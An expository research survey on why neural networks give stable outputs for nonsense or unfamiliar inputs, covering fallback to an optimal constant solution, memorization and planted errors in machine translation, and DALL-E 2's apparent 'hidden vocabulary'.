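Diffusion models train on noise, so noise is a familiar input to them even though it looks like nonsense to people. A made-up word in a prompt is different, because training gives the model no picture to go with it. Researchers could easily apply the same method to made-up words by training two text-to-image models on non-overlapping sets of captioned pictures, giving both the same word, and checking whether both draw the same thing, such as birds. The models may not agree, because the agreement found so far concerns inputs for which the training data determine an answer. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

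In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave four versions of Stable Diffusion an ordinary prompt rather than nonsense, "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", with 1,000 samples of starting noise. Versions 1.3 and 1.4, which continued training from the same earlier version on the same data, matched 63% of the time. The other pairs, which had trained on different subsets, matched less than 21% of the time, even though Zhang and colleagues had lowered the similarity needed for a match from 0.6 to 0.4. The versions were not independent, since each later one started from the weights of an earlier one.

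The same experiment shows that a test with made-up words would have to compare the subjects of the pictures, which a copy-detection score doesn't measure. When Zhang and colleagues kept the prompt but changed the noise, almost no pictures matched by that score, though presumably most still showed an astronaut on a horse. DALL-E 2's birds were interesting for this kind of stability, in which the same subject kept appearing in different pictures.

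Some evidence suggests that agreement weakens on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues had several models fill in the missing center square of a picture, a task that feeds the network partly finished pictures unlike those in its training. Models of the same type still agreed well, but convolutional networks and transformers agreed much less than they had when starting from pure noise. Scores between the two types stayed above 0.5 for one picture but fell below 0.3 for another. The unfamiliar inputs are only one possible cause, because the method also uses the network's derivatives, which may differ between designs even when the outputs match. Kaiser and Kollmann also cite 2025 work by Song and colleagues, in which better diffusion models became more accurate on the inputs they were likely to meet in training and less accurate elsewhere.

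If two models trained on separate pictures drew birds for the same made-up word, no particular training picture could be responsible, provided the experimenters had removed duplicates. They would also have to retrain the component that turns prompts into embeddings, because many image generators use a ready-made one, and sharing it could be enough to produce the agreement. If one model drew birds and the other bicycles, the result would be harder to interpret, because each might have memorized something different or mapped the word to something arbitrary. Training another pair on the same pictures, with new random starting weights, would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

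## Networks that fall back on an average answer

Two models trained on separate sets of pictures could also draw the same thing for a made-up word if neither used the word. Under the fallback explanation, each model would give its default answer, which is nearly the same for models trained on large samples of the same data. Most of the direct evidence for this explanation comes from networks that classify pictures, predict numbers or answer quiz questions.

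### The optimal constant solution

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, define the optimal constant solution as the single answer that would minimize the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

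Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula.

The best constant answer depends on the loss. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability on the correct class, so their best constant answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With squared error, it is the average of the correct answers, so a network trained to guess the ages of people aged 20, 30 and 70 would fall back on 40. Some networks predict a mean and a spread, using what Kang and colleagues call a Gaussian loss. Their best constant answer is the mean and spread of all the training answers, and this spread is usually much wider than in a good prediction for any one input.

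Abstaining can also be the best constant answer. In one task, a network predicted the reward for each possible action on a CIFAR-10 photograph, which belongs to one of ten classes. Naming the right class earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. A guess made without looking at the photograph is right one time in ten, so its average reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. A system that chose using only these averages would always abstain.

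### Predictions on unfamiliar inputs

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions as well as Amazon reviews. They then tested them on less familiar material, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces, and skin photographs from other countries. The experiments covered cross-entropy, squared-error and Gaussian losses.

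A simple classifier, trained to tell test examples from training examples, was used to measure how unfamiliar each test set was. The score was the average probability the classifier gave to the right answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier can always tell them apart. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution with all three losses and with both pictures and text.

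The networks with the Gaussian loss predicted a larger spread as inputs became less familiar, as the optimal constant solution requires. This suggests that they were not just producing smaller numbers for unfamiliar inputs, which could give a similar result in a classifier because equal scores for all classes mean equal probabilities.

The reward-predicting networks abstained more often as pictures became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained. This qualifies Rush's point that a network must produce something fluent "at all costs". If training makes declining the best answer to give without knowing the input, a network may decline on unfamiliar inputs even if its training data contained no examples of nonsense.

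The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from pictures. Kang and colleagues used only one text dataset, and they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the classifier got wrong, to increase the difference from the training data. Classifiers tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have brought the predictions closer to the average.

### How the signal fades

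Each layer of a network multiplies its input $\phi$ by a table of weights $W$, adds biases $b$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$, giving the output $\sigma(W\phi + b)$. The biases are the same for every input, so when $W\phi$ is close to zero, the layer outputs nearly the same numbers whatever the input was.

The size of $W\phi$ depends on both the direction and the magnitude of $\phi$. Suppose a layer computes $3x_1 + 0x_2 + 5$. The input $(10, 0)$ gives 35, but the equally large input $(0, 10)$ gives only the bias, 5, because the weight on $x_2$ is zero.

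Kang and colleagues measured this in networks that classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, less of each layer's input lay in the directions its weights responded to most. The signal $W\phi$ shrank in the later layers, and the shrinkage grew from layer to layer. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero and computed the output from the biases alone, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. They found similar patterns in a larger ImageNet network and in networks with layer normalization.

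They also proved a limited version of this for idealized ReLU networks. When these networks are very deep and wide, training leaves each layer responding to little more than one direction, so the signal from an input outside that direction nearly disappears. The final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It approximates the best constant answer if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they do.

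Kang and colleagues make this claim only for inputs with many dimensions, and even there they say it holds often but not always. The ReLU network that Rocha and colleagues trained on $x^2$ seems to conflict with it, because the output kept growing outside the training range, but that network's input was a single number, which could vary along only one dimension. A distorted photograph can differ from the training data in thousands of directions, most of which may have little effect on the weights.

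They report two exceptions. One is adversarial digits, which they made by changing the pixels of ordinary digits in the direction that increased the classifier's loss. These were less familiar than normal digits by the score above, but the predictions were farther from the constant answer, and the signal was larger at every layer. This is probably because the changes pushed the input toward directions to which the weights respond. If so, we shouldn't expect a default answer to nonsense that someone has optimized to get a strong reaction.

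The other exception was a network that predicted people's ages from their faces. Blurring moved its predictions toward the average, but scattered noisy pixels made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If they are right, this case fits the learned-association explanation, because the network linked noise to age in a way a person would not expect.

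### From probabilities to a repeated output

Suppose a model chooses among outputs A, B and C, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its training answers. Its final biases are the logarithms of these shares, about −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Softmax undoes the logarithms, so if the input adds nothing to the biases, the probabilities are again 50%, 30% and 20%.

If a familiar input adds 3 to the score of C, the probability of C rises from 20% to 83%. If only a tenth of that signal gets through, the input adds 0.3 and the probability rises to only 25%, close to C's share in the training data.

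Whether the output is stable depends on how the system chooses from these probabilities. If it draws at random, it gives A about half the time, and the chance that ten seeds all give the same output is about one in a thousand. If it always takes the most likely output, it gives A every time, for this input and for any other whose signal has faded. The second case would look like a model that had learned a fixed response to nonsense, though its probabilities are as spread out as in the first.

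Defaults of this kind could explain why many unrelated inputs sometimes produce the same output. Possible examples are the stock phrases that OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper writes for silence and the near-identical pictures that the image generator Midjourney produced in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston, 2025).

### Changing the default of a language model

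If a default comes from the training answers, changing those answers should change the default. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The model could already answer some of the questions in this set, and others were unfamiliar to it.

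They expected the model to learn a "blind guess" for the unfamiliar questions, the one distribution of answers that minimizes the loss on all of them together:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(g, s_i)$$

Here $g^*$ is the blind guess, $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, and $s_i$ is the answer or reward attached to example $i$. This is the optimal constant solution again, but computed only from the examples the model couldn't work out.

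In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. Half the training questions were unfamiliar, meaning that the original model gave the correct answer less than about 70% probability. In one model's training set, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another's, half were B and half were C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

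Another experiment used trivia questions with short written answers. Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model got more than 6 of 12 attempts wrong. When they fine-tuned a model on the true answers, it gave wrong answers more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer instead. They also trained a model on the same number of "I don't know" answers without tying them to unfamiliar questions, and it said "I don't know" about equally often at every level of familiarity. The default therefore depended on which training questions had the answer "I don't know", not just on how many did.

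Rewards had the same effect. In a version of the multiple-choice task with an option to abstain, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. A random guess among four letters scores $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$ on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, but it increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

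Kang and colleagues used this to make longer answers more accurate. They trained models to write short biographies and plot summaries, using a reward model that rated whether each stated fact was true. One reward model was trained on data in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it gave unfamiliar claims low scores. With this reward model, 64% of the stated facts in biographies and 80% in plot summaries were true. The figures were 53% and 54% with a reward model trained on another model's answers, and 47% and 45% without rewards. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model trained without rewards described a small yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with the first reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films with puppets.

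These results support the fallback explanation because the experimenters predicted each default from the formula and then moved it by changing the answers to a whole group of questions. If a model answers "I don't know" because many training examples have that answer, removing any one of them should make almost no difference, so the output isn't memorized in the sense used here. The evidence from B and C is less clear, because a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would give B with near certainty for some questions and C for others, which also averages to 50% each. Removing single examples would settle this, but Kang and colleagues did not report such a test.

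Kang and colleagues chose questions that resembled the fine-tuning data in form but required knowledge the model lacked, so the results don't show how it would respond to gibberish.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) suggests how a language model can apply a default to the right questions. It reports directions in a model's internal activity that mark whether the model recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. By changing the activity along these directions, the researchers could make a chat model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones. They had found the directions in the model before its chat training, which apparently attached refusals to an existing signal. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude, which declines by default unless a "known entity" signal overrides this.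 A default can therefore result from an active signal that something is unfamiliar, as well as from a signal that fades.

### Text generators

The 2023 experiments used classifiers and regression models, which predict numbers, so they don't show that text or image generators behave the same way. Later work has found similar behavior in language models. Without information about the context, a language model can do no better than predict each token according to its frequency in the training data.

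Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) found in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* that, early in training, translation models predict each token at close to its overall frequency, whatever the context. But a normal model is more complex than the worked example with A, B and C. The translation models' final biases hardly changed during ordinary training, so the models must have stored the frequencies elsewhere. When Meister and colleagues set those biases to the logarithms of the token frequencies before training, the translations were as good or better on five of six datasets.

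Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, located them in the table of weights that turns a model's final internal state into token scores. In 14 models from four families, a single direction accounted for 75 to 92% of the variation in the logarithms of the token frequencies. They could then write the probability of a token $w$ as

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(w)^{\lambda}\, L_{\text{context}}(w),$$

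where $p_{\text{prior}}$ approximates the token frequencies, $L_{\text{context}}$ is what the context contributes, and $\lambda$ shows how strongly the frequencies count. With $\lambda = 1$ and no contribution from the context, the frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stay as they are. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

On normal Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the model received more context. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and when they switched to a different article partway through, it jumped and then fell again. Larger models generally had a lower $\lambda$. After about 250 tokens of normal text, it was 0.86 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.44 in one with 3 billion, and close to zero in one with 70 billion. Changing $\lambda$ directly moved a model's predictions toward or away from the token frequencies.

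A model with a high $\lambda$ can still use its input, because the context can favor particular tokens. Token frequencies alone can't explain the Maori prophecy. The most common tokens are punctuation marks and articles, so a system that always chose the most common token might write a row of commas. But a text model adds each token it generates to its context. A default first word therefore gives it some familiar context, and it could continue from there to the same specific sentence every time.

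Researchers can test models with made-up names in otherwise familiar prompts. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete lists such as 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an invented artist. None of the Pythia models declined. Smaller ones mostly repeated themselves, and the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Random sampling reduced repetition but led to more invented facts. The researchers also looked for passages copied from the training data and found none. These models had no single default for all unfamiliar inputs. The prompt still specified manga, so the relevant average would be over lists of manga rather than over all text.

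### Image generators

For an image generator, a complete fallback would not give a blurred average picture. Let $D(z, c)$ be its best guess at the clean picture behind a noisy picture $z$ when the prompt is $c$. Without a prompt, the best guess is

$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}_{c \mid z}\,[D(z, c)],$$

the average over all prompts, weighted by how well each fits the noisy picture. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) proves an equivalent formula. Early in generation, nearly every prompt fits and the guess is a blur. As a shape emerges, fewer prompts fit, and the result is a sharp picture of some subject. Different starting noise leads to different subjects, just as random draws gave different letters in the example with A, B and C.

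If 2% of the training pictures showed birds, a model that ignored a made-up word would draw birds for about 2% of seeds. A word that gives birds nearly every time needs another explanation, unless the model's default output is mostly birds. The trivia experiments don't rule that out, because the default may be an average over only the training pictures whose captions the model couldn't use.

The word might also carry a weak signal that the generator amplifies. Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which Liu and colleagues explain is meant to sample from a distribution proportional to $p(x \mid c)^{1+w}\,p(x)^{-w}$, where $w$ sets the strength. Suppose a word raises the share of bird images only from 2% to 4%. With $w = 3$, the formula raises it to about 26%. Guidance therefore pushes outputs away from the default and exaggerates whatever the model has associated with the word.

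The signal can also stay strong when a prompt is unfamiliar. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025), researchers trained a small diffusion model on 200,000 pictures of circles that varied in size, color and background. The training pictures covered one basic combination and the three that differed from it in a single attribute. The model also correctly drew the four combinations missing from its training. Those prompts combined familiar parts in new ways, as does a made-up word that a model splits into known tokens.

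## Translation models: memorized sentences and planted errors

The most direct experimental support for the overfitting explanation comes from machine translation, the task that produced the Maori prophecy. The main experiments date from 2018 and 2021 and used models that are tiny by current standards, so researchers could retrain them many times and deliberately put errors in their training data.

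### One added word

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018; usually cited in later papers as Lee et al.) showed that translation models could produce text unrelated to the source sentence, and called this hallucination. The word later came to cover other unsupported output, such as claims in a summary that are missing from the original document (*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). Here it has its original meaning.

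The researchers started with a sentence that the model translated reasonably well, inserted one extra token, and had the model translate it again. They counted a hallucination if the two translations had almost no words in common. According to the web page *Hallucination*, which summarizes the paper, they could make a German-English model hallucinate on 73% of test sentences when it picked the most likely token at each step, and on 48% when it compared several candidate sentences as it went along. A small transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time.

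Adding altered copies of all the training sentences to the training data made hallucinations much rarer, but mainly for the kinds of token and the positions that those copies covered. We would expect this if ordinary training leaves the output for altered inputs underconstrained, since the extra examples would constrain it only for similar inputs.

### Memorized sentences

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt proposed in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) that a model is most likely to hallucinate on altered versions of sentences it has memorized. They scored memorization with the formula for $\text{mem}(x)$ from the first section, using $M$ to measure how closely a model's translation matches the reference. If the match averages 0.95 for models trained with the sentence and 0.35 for models trained without it, the score is 0.60.

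Each of the ten models had 42 million parameters and was trained on a random 101,000 of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. On average, about six models had trained on any given pair and four had not. One of the highest memorization scores, 0.94, went to "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Some errors in the data scored low. One pair, which matched the German for "and we had no idea where he was" with an English sentence about a solved technological problem, scored only 0.08, apparently because the models had failed to learn it.

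Raunak and colleagues then took the 100 sentences with the highest scores and 100 random ones from the rest. They put each of 30 common words in front of every sentence, which gave up to 3,000 altered inputs per group. When they computed the scores with the metric chrF, 51 of the memorized sentences produced at least one hallucination, for a total of 431, while only 1 of the random sentences produced any, and it produced 1. With the metric BLEU, 42 memorized sentences and 2 random ones produced hallucinations, and with exact matching, 8 and 4 did.

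Raunak and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap to coarser metrics. chrF gives credit for every short run of letters that two texts share, BLEU for shared words and phrases, and exact matching only when the whole sentence is right. Suppose the models that trained on a sentence always reproduce its translation with one word changed, while the others translate it badly. The sentence gets a high chrF score but an exact-match score of zero, so it drops out of the memorized group. With only ten models, exact matching also gives many sentences the same score, so the choice of the top 100 is probably somewhat arbitrary. A difference of 8 to 4 could easily be due to chance, unlike one of 51 to 1.

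This experiment links hallucinations to memorized inputs. It doesn't show that the outputs were memorized, because the test checks only whether the translation changed completely, not where the new one came from. The added word made the model lose the translation it had memorized. The inputs were also far from nonsense, since a training sentence with one common word in front of it is about as close to the training data as a new input can be.

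Memorized sentences also tend to be odd, but Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) found evidence in *Memorisation Cartography* that oddness alone does not explain why models hallucinate on them. They computed memorization scores from 40 models for each of five language pairs, with a million sentence pairs per language pair. Hallucinations came more often from sentences with high scores in English-Dutch models that had trained on those sentences, but not in models trained on other data.

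The same work suggests that a memorized sentence can make the model more reliable on other sentences, even when it is fragile itself. Dankers and colleagues removed groups of sentences from the training data and retrained the models. Losing highly memorized sentences generally hurt the models most and made them more prone to hallucinate. Models trained on sentences chosen for their high predicted scores hallucinated less than models trained on random ones.

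### Planted errors

In their other experiment, Raunak and colleagues changed the training data, which gives stronger evidence about causes. They trained one model on the 160,000 good pairs and four more on the same pairs plus 21,000 wrong ones, in which the translation belonged to another sentence. Each of the four had a different set of wrong pairs, depending on whether the sources, the translations or both were repeated. All five models then translated the same 21 test sentences. The table shows the results as numbers of sentences, converted from the paper's percentages.

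| Wrong pairs added | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 sources, each with its own translation | 7 hallucinations, none copied | 3 hallucinations, none copied |
| 21,000 sources sharing 21 translations | 9 hallucinations, 8 copied | 2 hallucinations, both copied |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 translations | 16 repetitive loops | 10 repetitive loops |
| 21 pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | Planted translations reproduced | Planted translations reproduced |
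| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |

The models trained on 21,000 different sources had never seen the test sentences. The models trained on only 21 sources were tested on those same sources, so they had learned wrong translations for them directly.

Models copied training sentences in response to new inputs only when trained on the set with 21,000 sources and 21 shared translations. Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future, the German-English model produced a sentence about a football player who had never experienced a victory like this. The model whose wrong pairs had no repetition also hallucinated, but its output for the same sentence was "the us, in particular, is not alone". This vague sentence could appear in many news reports and looks more like the default answer that the fallback explanation predicts.

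Since the clean model never hallucinated on these sentences, the planted pairs must have caused the copying. The size of the effect is uncertain, because there were only 21 test sentences and the two directions gave very different results. Ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the problem, because on normal German sentences the copying model scored 33.3 BLEU points out of 100 and the clean model 33.7.

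It is doubtful whether the copying model overfitted. About 12% of its training pairs followed the rule that sentences of a certain kind get one of 21 fixed translations. The rule produces wrong translations, but a model that learned it would do better on new pairs from the same contaminated source. Removing one of the 1,000 pairs that shared a translation would make almost no difference to the output. So although the model copies training text, this isn't memorization in the strict sense, which requires the output to depend on one or a few examples.

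The copying also has much in common with the fallback explanation. If a model can recognize a sentence as the planted kind but can't tell which translation goes with it, its best guess gives each of the 21 translations a probability of 1 in 21. This is an average answer, like those Kang and colleagues shifted by changing the answers to unfamiliar questions.

Even a model that is unsure whether a sentence is of the planted kind may copy a fixed translation. If it gives a probability of one half to the sentence being planted, each fixed translation gets $0.5/21$, or about 2.4%. If the model is 80% sure of each word in a correct 15-word translation, that translation gets $0.5 \times 0.8^{15}$, or about 1.8%. A system that looks for the most probable sentence would always choose one of the 21 copies. A default answer can therefore be a word-for-word copy, provided that enough training examples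 share it.

### Copying without planted errors

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether copying happens without planted errors. They trained a German-English model on two thirds of an ordinary collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs. Professional translators checked 3,415 of its translations, most of which the researchers had picked as suspicious, and found 294 hallucinations. In 118 of these, the translators saw no connection to the source. The 118 included only 44 different sentences, so different inputs often produced the same output. Only 4 of the 44 sentences were exact copies of translations in the training data, but the 44 sentences did contain long passages that were common there.

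Some of these outputs were less detached from their inputs than the label implies. A German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows to enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The translation is wrong, but both sentences would fit in a text about a hotel. The model may have detected the topic and produced a stock sentence about it, as the learned-association explanation predicts.

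Guerreiro and colleagues also found that most hallucinations were unstable. They took 200 suspicious translations, had the model produce ten alternatives for each with random parts of the network switched off, and kept the one with the highest automatic quality score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. Hallucinations with no connection to the source were the hardest to correct this way, which fits the researchers' suggestion that these are most closely tied to the training data.

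Memorization can make a model give many inputs the same output. In *Finding Memo*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) used a different measure, counting a translation as memorized if a model reproduced it exactly when given at most three quarters of the source sentence. In an English-German model trained on 48.2 million pairs, they found 520 memorized translations among the 208,242 training sentences they checked, or 0.25%. For example, the training data paired "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with "Warum in Peru studieren?", which omits "Spanish Courses". The model gave the same translation when they replaced "Spanish" with "University", "Short" or "Summer".

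Across the 520 sentences, changing a word near the end left the memorized translation intact about half the time, but changing the first word did so only 8% of the time. Putting an exclamation mark in front of the sentence produced a new translation for 339 of them, and the new translations were generally much better. In the 2021 experiment, adding a word in the same position often caused hallucinations. The two studies used different models and definitions of memorization, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that disturbing a memorized sentence can have opposite effects.

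Raunak and Menezes also entered sentences their model had memorized into Google's and Microsoft's public translation systems, and got some of the same kind of errors. They infer that separately built systems can pick up the same false associations from shared data.

Larger models show the same influence of shared data. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested a family of models trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web in 100 languages. None of the family's three main models hallucinated when translating slightly altered English sentences into five languages with plenty of training data. But on unaltered text, the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, hallucinated on an average of 11% of sentences for language pairs with little data. A few very bad pairs raised that average, and the median was about 2%.

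Some hallucinations in these languages were toxic sentences that recurred across different sources and several models. Guerreiro and colleagues found translations that matched them exactly in the web data used to build the training set. When a hallucination had no connection to its source, sending the source to another model of the same family often failed to remove it, while a model from outside the family usually did better. This is good evidence for Colbath's guess that a model with little data for a language may reproduce pieces of that data. It doesn't show whether the model memorized a few examples or learned a false rule from many bad pairs.

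Copying can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a small translation model on a larger model's output, a method called distillation. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared distilled models with small models trained on the original translations, using collections of 12 to 48 million sentence pairs. By the three-quarters measure, the distilled models had memorized 57% more of the original data, though they had trained only on the larger model's translations. They were also about 14% more likely to give the same translation for at least five different sources.

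One distilled model added the web address "AmarillasLatinas.net" to a translation when the source no longer contained it, because the address had been in the full training sentence. But Dankers and Raunak found that models rarely reproduced the worst translations in the data, and that the distilled models often gave better ones. Models seem to learn bad translation pairs only when the pairs have some regularity, such as repetition.

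### How much hallucinations depend on the source

Rush described the Maori prophecy as unconnected to its input. If that were true of hallucinations in general, the network would hardly use the source sentence when producing them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested this on an English-Chinese model trained on 18 million sentence pairs. They misspelled or capitalized words in the source text, or added a token to it, and collected about 2,200 cases in which the change turned a good translation into a hallucination. In one case, after a few misspellings, the model translated a passage about elections and convention delegates as Chinese text about administrators' right to delete comments.

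For each output token, they traced the model's prediction back through the network and divided the credit, which totals 1, between the source sentence and the part of the translation already written. The source's share was about 0.1 higher for hallucinations than for normal translations. But in hallucinations, most of the credit went to a few source tokens, often near the beginning, and stayed on them as the output grew, whereas in a normal translation it moves through the source sentence.

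Xu and colleagues trained a tiny classifier to recognize these patterns in altered sentences, then tested it on hallucinations from unaltered text. Given one hallucination and one other translation, it identified the hallucination 91% of the time for German-English and 97% for English-Chinese. The patterns therefore don't depend on the artificial changes.

These results count against the idea that a hallucinating model ignores its input, though a model can use a few source tokens without translating them. It may use the opening words as a cue for a memorized sentence, which would fit the Peru example. It may also associate those words with a topic, as it seems to have done with the hotel. A weaker version of the fallback explanation is still possible, because shares that add up to 1 don't measure how strong the signal is. If the signals from the source and the earlier output both fade, the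 source can keep its share while having little effect on the result.

### Language models as translators

Many translation systems now use large language models, which hallucinate rarely and in different ways from older systems. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) translated 500,000 English news sentences with ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2. An automatic check flagged 0.01% of the German translations and 0.46% of the Chinese ones as hallucinations. Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made hallucinations more likely. But different sentences caused them in different target languages, so an unusual source sentence is not enough to explain them.

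Most of these hallucinations were not stable across random choices. For their training data, Tang and colleagues collected 16,843 hallucinated translations and had the same model produce a batch of new translations for each source. The best one passed the check in 99% of cases. They then trained the model to prefer the better versions, which cut hallucinations by 96% on average in the five target languages they used and by 89% in three others. Such a broad improvement would be surprising if each hallucination came from a separate memorized sentence.

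Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, report on language models in commercial translation. They still found some endless repetition, such as of the Italian word for "wait", but much of the unwanted text consisted of refusals, comments and plausible additions. When asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one model produced a comment that a fraction needs no translation, followed by a Japanese version. The forced-output explanation, as applied to older systems, assumed that a model must produce a translation for every input, which is no longer true of a model that can refuse or comment.

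The additions can be only a word or two. One English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch sentence that named North Korea. Vasileva and Sim count this as a hallucination because the source doesn't name the country. The choice of country is hardly arbitrary, though, because news reports often mention North Korea in such sentences. A model could learn the association from thousands of them without memorizing any.

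## Made-up words in image generators

A made-up word has no meaning for people to recognize. When an image generator keeps drawing the same subject for one, the model may have learned something about the word's parts, it may be copying a picture, or the consistency may be an accident.

### Birds and bugs from DALL-E 2

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, introduced in April 2022, often produced gibberish when a prompt asked for a picture with writing in it. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) entered this gibberish back into the model as a prompt. They could only send prompts and look at the results, not inspect the model's internal workings.

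They first asked for a picture likely to contain words on some topic, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." Then they transcribed the writing by eye and used pieces of it as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, and they suggested that the farmers might be talking about birds that were getting at the vegetables. When they repeated the request for farmers, they found a third phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest.

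When Daras and Dimakis combined the phrases, asking for the first "eating" the second, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. The bird phrase kept much of its effect when they asked for different styles, although it sometimes gave flying insects instead of birds. They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

They reported that much of the writing they transcribed gave random pictures, and that finding a reliable phrase took a lot of experimentation with different prompts and pieces of text. They don't say how many strings they tried, and with enough attempts a few consistent ones would turn up by chance. They also had some choice in how to transcribe the writing. For example, they read the text in a picture of two whales talking about food as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", or something close to it, and got pictures of seafood when they used it as a prompt.

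Daras and Dimakis conjecture that CLIP, the network that turns DALL-E 2's prompts into embeddings, gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" an embedding close to that of "bird", although they did not measure this. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption would get similar embeddings. If they are right, the image generator receives nearly the same input as it would for "bird", so it should produce birds from every seed. We would still need to know why CLIP gives the phrase and "bird" similar embeddings.

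### Is it a vocabulary?

One of the first critics was Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. As Sankaran (2022) reports in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests*, Hilton argued that words in a real language should keep their meaning in longer prompts. But adding "3d render" to the bug phrase produced sea-related things instead of bugs. Hilton thought Daras and Dimakis had been lucky with the whales, and that the results looked more like random noise than a secret language.

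Hilton did accept that the bird phrase produced birds every time, and said "there's for sure something to this". Hilton's best guess, quoted in Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*, was that this happened by chance, or possibly because the phrase looks like the two-part Latin name of a species.

Daras responded to the objection about luck with another example. A picture of two men talking about soccer contained the word "tiboer", and using that word as a prompt produced sports in about four out of ten images. But we can't judge that figure without knowing how often other gibberish produces sports.

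AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* describes informal experiments with made-up words in DALL-E 2. A request for the marshmallow shapes in a breakfast cereal produced a picture with the word "Hamarkys" in it. Used as a prompt, the word gave food in bowls, so it seemed to be related to cereal. But "cnlomeno", from a picture that was supposed to list common mammals, also gave food in bowls, along with some grand architecture. If gibberish often produces pictures of food, getting seafood from the whales' subtitles is weak evidence that the subtitles meant anything.

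AI Weirdness also tried "wltlttf", a paint color name invented by an old neural network unrelated to DALL-E 2. It too gave crisp pictures of identifiable things, so clear pictures alone don't show that a string has a hidden meaning. The blog guessed that the writing in DALL-E 2's pictures is not entirely random. "Te at Ecnge", which begins with the letters of "tea" and came from a picture of tea leaves, gave mostly tea.

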